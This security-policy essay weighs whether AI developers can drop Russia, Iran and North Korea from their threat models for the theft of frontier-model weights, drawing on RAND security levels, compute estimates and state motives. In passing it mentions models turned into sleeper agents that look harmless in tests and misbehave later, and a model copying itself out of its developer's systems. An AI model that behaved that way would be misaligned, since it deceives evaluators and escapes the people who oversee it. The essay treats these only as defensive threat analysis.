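States have acquired one another's hacking tools. In 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. North Korea used one of them in WannaCry, which RAND says infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. The GRU used the same tool in NotPetya, a destructive attack estimated to have cost more than $10 billion. The security company Symantec later reported that a Chinese group had used versions of some of these tools more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published them.

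Access can also pass between states. In 2019, British and American agencies reported that Turla, a group linked to Russian intelligence, had taken over Iranian hackers' tools and servers and used them to spy on victims in dozens of countries. The Iranians were almost certainly unaware. US agencies reported in 2024 that hackers linked to the Iranian government had given ransomware groups access to victims' networks for a share of the ransom.

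The evidence that governments willingly share stolen technology with each other is weaker. Russia signed an information security agreement with Iran in 2021 and broader partnership treaties with North Korea in 2024 and Iran in 2025. These agreements make cooperation more plausible, but they don't show that any stolen data has been shared. No government is publicly known to have given another the stolen weights of a frontier model.

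A government that stole such a model would also have reasons not to share the weights, since each additional copy would reduce its advantage and make the theft more likely to be discovered. The government could instead let an ally use the model through an online interface, which would give the ally much of the benefit.

If states did share stolen weights, the case for stopping the strongest state would be stronger, since keeping Iran out would achieve less if China then gave Iran a copy. But strong states could also get weights from weaker ones. North Korea could sell a stolen model to Russia, or a Russian intelligence service could take one from poorly protected Iranian servers, much as Turla took over Iranian hacking tools. Stopping a weak state from stealing the weights therefore also removes one route by which a strong state could get them.

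### If China joined a safety regime

Putting all states in one category also fits badly with Anthropic's recommendation for models that greatly accelerate research. That recommendation bases the level of security on the strongest plausible attacker outside a credible safety regime.

While China is outside, it is the obvious reference attacker for an American developer, which should plan for top-priority operations. If China joined, Russia could become the reference attacker, and the required security level would depend on whether Russia can mount an OC5 operation against an AI company. SL4 would be enough if Russia could reach only OC4, but the evidence that it can reach OC5 is moderately strong, so SL5 would remain the safer target. If Russia joined too, Iran and North Korea would become the main concern, and SL4 would probably match the most demanding operations they can plausibly run.

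This reasoning depends on what "plausible" means. If it refers only to ability, the next reference attacker after China might be a US ally such as Israel, which press investigations link to Stuxnet. Russia comes next only if the word also covers intent, and Anthropic does not make clear whether it does.

An agreement that bound Chinese AI companies but not China's intelligence services would leave the most capable attackers free to continue. Even a government that had signed might keep spying, since states often spy on their partners. Members would need a way to detect cheating, but most sophisticated operations never become public. The agreement would also have to stop members from accepting stolen models. Otherwise China could comply with a ban on theft and still buy stolen weights from North Korea.

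A developer should therefore be slow to weaken its defences if China joins. RAND expects some SL5 measures to take years to implement, but a government can leave an agreement in a day, and nobody can take back weights stolen before the defences are rebuilt. China's membership would be a better reason to reorder new work than to remove existing protections. For example, a developer might give less priority to replacing Chinese components and more to countering Russian agents.

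### What a single category costs

The main drawback of putting all states in one category is that defence against them looks all-or-nothing. If the only goal is to stop "nation-states", a company fails at SL3 and still fails after spending heavily to reach SL4. For example, the summary of *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk by a former member of Anthropic's security team, puts companies at SL2 to SL3 and then calls for SL5 without discussing SL4.

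Labs can already move towards SL4 in small steps. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on some systems, which is an SL4 measure. Anthropic's limit on outgoing data is a partial step, because the company enforces it through the network, while SL4 requires enforcement through hardware. OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*), which could help it meet RAND's SL4 benchmark for a security team with experience of dealing with intelligence agencies. None of these steps would stop a top-priority operation, but each should make a standard one harder.

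A company also needs a reason to accept the disruption that stronger security brings. According to Mehta, Rosen told the Financial Times that better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting employees' access. These measures could slow the development of new models, and managers may resist them if they hear only that China could still get in. The case for the measures is stronger if managers know that they would stop most North Korean and Iranian attempts, and most of the routine Russian and Chinese ones.

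The essay suggests that companies limit the burden by first protecting internal models that pose more risk than their best public model, such as versions without safeguards against misuse. This protection would be strong enough to stop at least OC4 attackers. Companies could then learn how the controls affect daily work before extending them to everything else.

Governments could misjudge their options in the same way. Mitch and colleagues consider requiring developers to meet security standards before they can sell AI to federal agencies. They rate the security this would achieve as medium, and do not credit it with defending against states. But they would build the requirement on FedRAMP, the government's existing security programme for cloud services, and RAND includes compliance with FedRAMP's "High" standard in its SL4 benchmark. The benchmark has many other items, so compliance alone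 would not bring a developer to SL4. It could still make some state operations harder, a benefit that is missed if security measures are judged only by whether they stop states.

Separating states is also risky, because a company that reaches SL4 could advertise that it stops "most state operations" and lose interest in SL5, even though the remaining operations may be the most harmful. The company could reduce that risk by saying which operations it still can't stop. Rosen also wants the government to share classified threat assessments with developers. Those would be most useful to a company that had already worked out how its defences should differ if the likely attacker were Russia, Iran or North Korea.

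## Whether these three states can be left out of the threat model

Much of the writing on the theft of frontier models assumes that the thief will be China. Few of these sources compare China with other states, and most don't suggest that a developer can ignore Russia, Iran and North Korea.

### Who focuses on China, and why

Dean's security forecast for *AI 2027* never mentions Russia, Iran or North Korea. China is the thief in the forecast because that is the scenario's plot, and Dean gives no reason to think other states are harmless. In one of the polls behind the forecast, taken at a workshop in November 2024, 21 of 27 participants agreed that "a state actor" would most likely steal weights from a US company before 2030, but the question did not specify which state.

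The September 2026 advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI covers only Chinese companies because it reports on one kind of campaign, distillation. It does not discuss which states might steal weights. The companies sent millions of requests to US models and trained their own models on billions of tokens of answers. They got around bans on Chinese customers by buying access through resellers known as "transfer stations", and they also shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew.

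If anything, distillation reduces China's need to steal weights more than it reduces other states' need, because it works best for companies that can train their own large models. A state with few chips could train a published model further on the collected answers, but the published model would limit the result. Such a state would gain more from stolen weights, which it could run without any training.

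The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article, argues for the focus on China. It cites estimates that Chinese AI was 7 to 10 months behind American AI, and notes that China's military already used American open models. It also argues that Chinese companies could get around US limits on chip exports by stealing an internal model and transferring its abilities to smaller, cheaper ones. The article cites CrowdStrike's finding that China-related hacking rose 150 percent in 2024.

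These are good reasons to put China first, but the article doesn't compare China with Russia, Iran or North Korea. One of its main proposals is that US intelligence agencies should warn developers about states' attempts to target them, which would help against all four countries.

Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* comes closer to arguing that weaker attackers can be left out. Banerjee writes that better hacking tools might one day let groups with little skill attack AI developers, but that these groups are not a concern because states would be worse. This does not apply to Russia, which the post treats as a state attacker. However, someone could extend the reasoning to Iran and North Korea by arguing that China would always be worse.

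An attacker can be less dangerous than China and still do great harm, so a developer needs more than that comparison to justify leaving Russia, Iran and North Korea out of its threat model. It might argue that they are not in the AI race, that they lack the computing power to use a stolen model, that they have other priorities, or that open-weight models already give them most of what they want.

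### Whether only China is in the race

It is largely true that China is the only serious competitor to the United States. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* uses a database from the research group Epoch AI and attributes nearly all the computing power behind frontier models to those two countries.

Russia has its own models, but Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, describes them as niche products, mainly for the Russian state. The best-known is GigaChat, from the state-owned bank Sberbank. A Wall Street Journal article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima reports that the best Russian model ranked 25th on a Russian-language leaderboard, behind older versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. That ranking makes it hard to believe Russian industry leaders' September 2025 estimate that Russia was only about six months behind the global leaders, reported in bne IntelliNews'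 *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (2025).

Nevo described two dangers to Rodriguez and Harris, strategic competition and misuse. But being in the AI race matters only for the first, where the thief needs an AI industry to turn the model into a lasting advantage. Misuse doesn't require such an industry, and it was Nevo's main concern, particularly where biological weapons were involved.

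A country that has fallen behind may also have more reason to steal. KCSI, a British site, attributes Russia's weakness in AI to a lack of advanced chips, which prevents it from training frontier models. Stealing a model would let Russia skip the training. Russia also wants to appear independent. A law that took effect on 1 September 2026 makes technological independence and the promotion of Russian AI abroad national goals, according to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling*.

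Selling a stolen American model as a Russian one would be risky, though. Banerjee points out that a developer could train its model to react to a secret phrase and then test any suspicious product for that reaction. Russia's intelligence services could use a stolen model privately with much less risk.

### How much computing power they have

In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's performance in clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, according to Epoch AI. China had 15 percent, and all other countries combined, including rich buyers in Europe, Japan and the Gulf, had about 10 percent. These shares are approximate because the dataset, which Epoch AI has since retired, covered only 10 to 20 percent of world capacity.

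Russia almost certainly has more AI chips than Iran or North Korea. Its imports of GPUs and other AI chips in 2024 were 84 percent below their pre-war level, according to the trade data in the Wall Street Journal article, although such data can miss smuggled chips. China and Hong Kong supplied 92 percent of those imports. Sberbank hopes to run GigaChat on Chinese chips, but China's own internet companies want the same ones, as Reuters (2026) reported in May.

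Russia is also short of money and electricity. Russian companies have suspended 38 data-centre projects over three years, according to TechCentral.ie's *Russia shuts down 38 data centres due to energy crisis* (2026). Siberia has spare power because a crackdown on illegal cryptocurrency mining freed 1.5 to 2 gigawatts there and in the Far East. But the main customer for new computing centres in the region would be China, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia turning Siberia into an AI computing hub*.

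The public evidence does not show how many chips Iran has. The National's *Smart drones and smuggled chips* (2025) describes small batches of older chips bought on grey markets at three times the world price. American cloud services block Iranian customers, and power cuts are common. Iranian officials once talked of investing $20 billion in AI, but the government has earmarked only $115 million. Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September* quotes a vice-president as saying that the equipment for a national computing centre had been procured.

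North Korea is the hardest to assess. Daily NK's *North Korea smuggles high-end computers and GPUs from China* (2026) reports purchases of this hardware for hacking and AI development. Patrick's *North Korea weaponizes banned Nvidia GPUs in push to steal more crypto* reports that South Korean researchers found North Korea using consumer graphics cards for AI research. The article calls the card the GeForce RTX 2700, probably a typo for the RTX 2070. The RTX 2070 has 8 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 125 of them just to hold a one-terabyte model, and the model would run slowly across that many.

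North Korea does not have to rely on chips at home. The Stimson Center, a US think tank, warned in an older analysis summarised by Data Center Dynamics that the country could rent cloud computing through shell companies. The cloud provider could discover a stolen model on its servers, but might never notice it if it doesn't inspect its customers' files.

### What it takes to run a stolen model

Developers keep the size of their frontier models secret, but an illustrative model with one trillion parameters (individual weights), stored at one byte each, would need about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight 141-gigabyte chips has 1,128 gigabytes, so it can hold the whole model and have about 128 gigabytes left for the conversations it is processing. It can process many conversations at once, so a single copy of the model could direct a number of hacking agents.

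Real models may be larger. Dean assumed an 8-terabyte model for the end of 2026, also at one byte per parameter. A model that size would take eight servers, or 64 chips.

Training a successor would take far more chips. If it takes 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, eight chips would need about 5,000 years. A country would need about 145,000 chips to finish in 100 days.

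| Use of the stolen model | Chips needed (illustrative) | Who could plausibly do it |
|---|---|---|
| Run one copy of a 1-terabyte model | 8 | All three |
| Run one copy of an 8-terabyte model | 64 | All three, with some effort |
| Run 100 copies of a 1-terabyte model | 800 | Russia; Iran and North Korea with difficulty |
| Train a successor in 100 days | 145,000 | None of the three |

The available evidence on the three states supports the table's last column. An older Tom's Hardware article, *Russia Plans to Use Banned Nvidia H100 GPUs*, identifies Yandex's Chervonenkis as Russia's most powerful supercomputer. It lists 1,592 "nodes", but the stated performance fits 1,592 individual Nvidia A100 chips. At 80 gigabytes each, those chips could hold about 100 copies of the one-terabyte model. Running that many would take up Yandex's largest machine, but a single copy would need only 16 chips.

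If a suitable server costs $300,000 on the open market and three times as much through smugglers, a smuggled one would take less than 1 percent of the $115 million that Iran's government has earmarked for AI. North Korea could pay for one many times over with the proceeds of the Bybit theft.

Export controls would not reliably stop purchases this small. Smugglers brought the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The 64 chips for the larger model are about one ten-thousandth of that. Smuggling chips into Iran or North Korea is much harder than smuggling them into China, but either country would need far fewer.

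Joshua Saxe, who founded the team at Meta that tested models' hacking abilities, told ChinaTalk that a machine small enough to fit in a bedroom can already run a near-frontier model with a trillion parameters. He did not expect the cost of computing to hold attackers back much.

Nevo added that the thief would need some understanding of machine learning, but he considered this minor compared with the effort of producing the weights. All three states have some expertise. The National reports that Iran ranks 15th in the world for AI research publications. North Korea has worked on AI for nearly 30 years. Russia has lost many of its best AI engineers since 2022, but its companies still build and run large models.

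The computing-power argument is therefore sound for strategic competition but weak for misuse. Russia, Iran and North Korea could not use a stolen model to overtake American developers or serve millions of customers, but they could run enough copies to help a team of hackers or weapons scientists. Intermediate uses, such as reading an entire population's messages, would depend on how many chips each state could collect.

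### Whether they have other priorities

Each of the three governments has more urgent concerns than frontier AI. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* finds that Russia is expanding its use of AI on the battlefield but is not competing with the major powers at the frontier. A drone needs a small model that runs on a cheap chip. A one-terabyte model would be no use on board, but it could help engineers write the drone's software.

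Iran is likely to prioritize rebuilding its missiles, drones and naval forces, according to Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026). The security company concludes that Iran's strategy does not depend on having the most advanced AI. In 2026, AI very likely sped up what Iran was already doing without creating new abilities.

But this describes how Iran used the AI it had, which was largely other people's public models. Before the war, Iran's priorities for AI were hacking, propaganda, military intelligence and domestic repression, and a stolen frontier model would help with all of them. Recorded Future cites the security firm HarfangLab, which found that the hackers behind one campaign against Iranian activists had built it quickly with AI, but that the AI could not make up for their lack of technical understanding. A better model might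 fill that gap.

The three states' priorities also give little reason to leave them out of the threat model, because the same AI model can serve very different priorities. The table applies Banerjee's list of possible motives to them, and its ratings are judgements. It omits the case of a model copying itself out of the developer's systems, because that would not be an outside attack.

| Motive | Computing power needed | How well it fits |
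|---|---|---|
| Sell the public access to the model | Very large | Poorly for all three: Banerjee argues that even Russia could not match OpenAI's prices |
| Learn how to build better models | Small to study the weights, very large to apply the lessons | Poorly: the weights reveal the architecture but little else |
| Remove the safeguards and misuse the model | Small | Well for all three |
| Sell the weights to another state | None | Best for North Korea |
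| Get a model before its release | Small for hacking, large for AI research | Moderately: best for hacking |
| Publish the weights | None | Poorly in peacetime, better for Iran during a conflict |

The two motives for stealing model weights that need the most computing power fit Russia, Iran and North Korea worst. A developer that considers only those two will conclude that the three states have no reason to steal weights, even though most of the other motives need few chips or none.

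Selling stolen weights may be less attractive to North Korea than it sounds. Banerjee suggests that a state might pay more than $100 million but doubts that the weights are worth that much if open-weight models are only a few months behind. Even at $100 million, a sale would bring in a fifteenth of what North Korean hackers took from Bybit. Banerjee also assumes that only countries in the AI race would buy. If so, China is the obvious buyer for weights that North Korea steals, so a developer that worries only about China still has a reason to keep North Korea out.

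### What open-weight models already provide

The best argument for leaving the three states out is that they can download a good model for free. The Wall Street Journal article reports that some leading Russian models already build on Chinese open ones. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* describes a wider shift toward Chinese technology.

A published model, like a stolen one, runs without the developer's monitoring. Saxe expects governments to further train open models such as GLM and Kimi for hacking, and suggests a large program might spend $100 million to $1 billion on this. He thinks second- and third-tier hacking programs, which would include those of Iran and North Korea, may gain more than the best ones.

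Saxe also observes that attackers still rely mostly on deception and known software flaws. A model that is good at finding new flaws may therefore help them less than its test scores suggest.

A thief gains the difference in capability between the stolen model and the best open one. The 7-to-10-month gap in the Cipher Brief article was between released models, and an unreleased model would be further ahead. Even a few months can matter for hacking, because the thief could find flaws that defenders with weaker models have missed and use them to install back doors that last much longer than the lead. For weapons, the gap matters if the frontier model can do something dangerous that no open model can. The thief would then get that capability earlier by the length of the gap, or by longer if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best weights.

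Cost also complicates the argument. Saxe's lower figure of $100 million is ten times the budget of a standard operation (OC4) on RAND's scale. If a stolen model could hack well without further training, stealing it might be cheaper than adapting an open one, although the theft could fail.

The open-weight argument also applies to China. Chinese companies make many of the best open models, so China has no more need than the other three states to steal a model for hacking or propaganda. A developer that accepts the argument for Iran should also accept it for Chinese misuse, which would leave strategic competition as its reason for guarding weights.

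Finally, some of the capability of open models comes from distillation. According to the September advisory, Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Russia, Iran and North Korea can therefore benefit from a Chinese company's distillation. The advisory recommends that US developers detect such campaigns and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. If that works, open models will probably fall further behind closed ones, and stolen weights will be more valuable to everyone who depends on open models.

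### How much extra attackers add to the risk

Suppose Chinese hackers make ten independent attempts to steal a model, each with a 5 percent chance of success. The chance that all ten fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, so the chance of at least one theft is about 40 percent. If Russia, Iran and North Korea each make two attempts with the same odds, the total rises to 16 and the chance of at least one theft rises to about 56 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁶). On these numbers, leaving out these three states would omit more than a quarter of the risk.

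The example overstates the weaker states' chance of success by setting it equal to China's. If each of the six extra attempts had a 2 percent chance instead, the total chance would be 47 percent.

The assumption that attempts are independent is the more serious problem. All the attackers face the same defences, so they tend to succeed or fail together. As an extreme case, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the company has a hidden weakness. If it does, each attempt has a 50 percent chance of success, and if it doesn't, every attempt fails. Each attempt still succeeds 5 percent of the time on average. But the chance of at least one theft is now just under 10 percent with ten attempts and barely higher with 16, because ten attempts are nearly always enough to exploit the weakness if it exists.

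| | 10 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one theft, independent attempts | 40% | 56% |
| Chance of at least one theft, shared hidden weakness | 10% | 10% |
| Average number of successful attempts, either case | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The last row is the same in both cases because averages add whether or not the attempts are independent. If a single theft does all the damage, as when the thief publishes the weights, extra attackers add little risk once their chances of success are closely linked. But they still add risk if each thief does its own damage, because a shared weakness lets several of them in.

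The real situation is between these cases. Two states that look for flaws in the same server software will probably succeed or fail together. But when a North Korean operative applies for a remote job, or Iran threatens an engineer's relatives, the attack tests defences that a Chinese hacking team might never touch. The three states therefore add most to the risk where their methods differ most from China's.

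These figures don't measure harm, which depends on who steals the model. For strategic competition, theft by China is by far the worst outcome, and the six extra attempts hardly matter unless the thief passes the model on. For misuse, the ranking is less clear. China has more people and chips to use a model, but it has more to lose from a catastrophe that damages the world economy, so a developer might reasonably fear one copy in North Korea more than a second copy in China.

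### Sabotage, extortion and publication

The argument so far has assumed that the attacker wants a secret copy of the model, but Iran's behaviour in 2026 shows that a state can be hostile to AI companies without wanting their models. During the war, Iran struck data centres in the Gulf. According to Manara Magazine (2026), it argued that commercial cloud services were legitimate targets because they were supporting US military and intelligence operations. Iranian media published a list of 30 technology sites in the region, including facilities of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. Small Wars Journal's *The Iran War* (2026) reports that Iran also directly threatened the offices and staff of US AI companies.

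The Middle East Institute judges that Iran meant the attacks to make the Gulf states hesitate over their AI plans, and that this failed. The strikes are evidence that Iran intends to harm the industry, but they don't show that it is interested in weights. They do make it hard to argue that Iran is too preoccupied to think about AI companies.

Sabotage calls for different defences from theft. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that RAND's work covered only the confidentiality of weights, and that protecting models from malicious changes was an additional field. An attacker who wants to delete or alter the weights does not have to move terabytes of data out, so a limit on outgoing data would not stop them. Backups and regular checks that nobody has changed the weights would help more.

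The Cipher Brief article warns of subtler sabotage, in which China could turn models meant for US infrastructure or defence into "sleeper agents" that appear harmless in tests and misbehave later. Researchers have built such models. Dean's forecast also includes sabotage between the United States and China. Neither covers Russia or Iran, though both have records of destructive hacking. Recorded Future reports that in May 2026 a group with links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps reprogrammed an Israeli industrial refrigeration system so that it would fail. That took detailed knowledge of the target, but corrupting a frontier model without anyone noticing would probably be much harder.

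Extortion would suit North Korea, which already steals for money. A thief could demand payment for not publishing the weights, and could prove it had them by showing a small part of the file. The company could not check whether the thief had deleted its copy after being paid.

A state can publish stolen weights without having the computing power to run the model or any use for it. Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to do so because other countries would learn of the theft and the diplomatic damage would be serious. This argument is persuasive for China, but less so for a government that is already at war with the United States, is under heavy sanctions, and can act through invented hacktivist groups. Iran regularly steals documents and leaks them to embarrass its enemies. Leaking a frontier model would hurt an American company, but it would also give the model to Iran's enemies and domestic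 opponents, so Iran would have some reason to hold back.

### Spending a limited budget

Defenders of the China-only focus can reply that no company can prepare for every attacker. China is the most likely to steal model weights, with the strongest competitive motive, a huge workforce and a steady supply of software flaws to exploit. Time spent on Iranian intelligence leaves a security team less time for the attacker most likely to succeed. Defences strong enough for China would also stop much of what Russia, Iran and North Korea could try.

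This is a good reason to spend most of the budget on China, but it justifies leaving the other three out only if including them costs more than it is worth. Many of the extra measures are cheap compared with isolated networks or special hardware. They include repeated identity checks on remote workers, confidential help for employees whose relatives a government has threatened, and tested backups. A company could adopt all of these without much delay to its defenses against China.

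Leaving these three states out also changes some decisions. Suppose a Chinese company develops a model as good as the best American one but keeps its weights private. A developer that considers only China might relax its security, because China would have little to gain from a theft. But Russia, Iran and North Korea would still have no such model, so they would still have a reason to steal the developer's weights.

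The location of data centres is another example. A developer worried only about China might see a site in the Gulf as no riskier than one in Texas. If it also planned for Iran, it would probably keep its unreleased weights out of the region.
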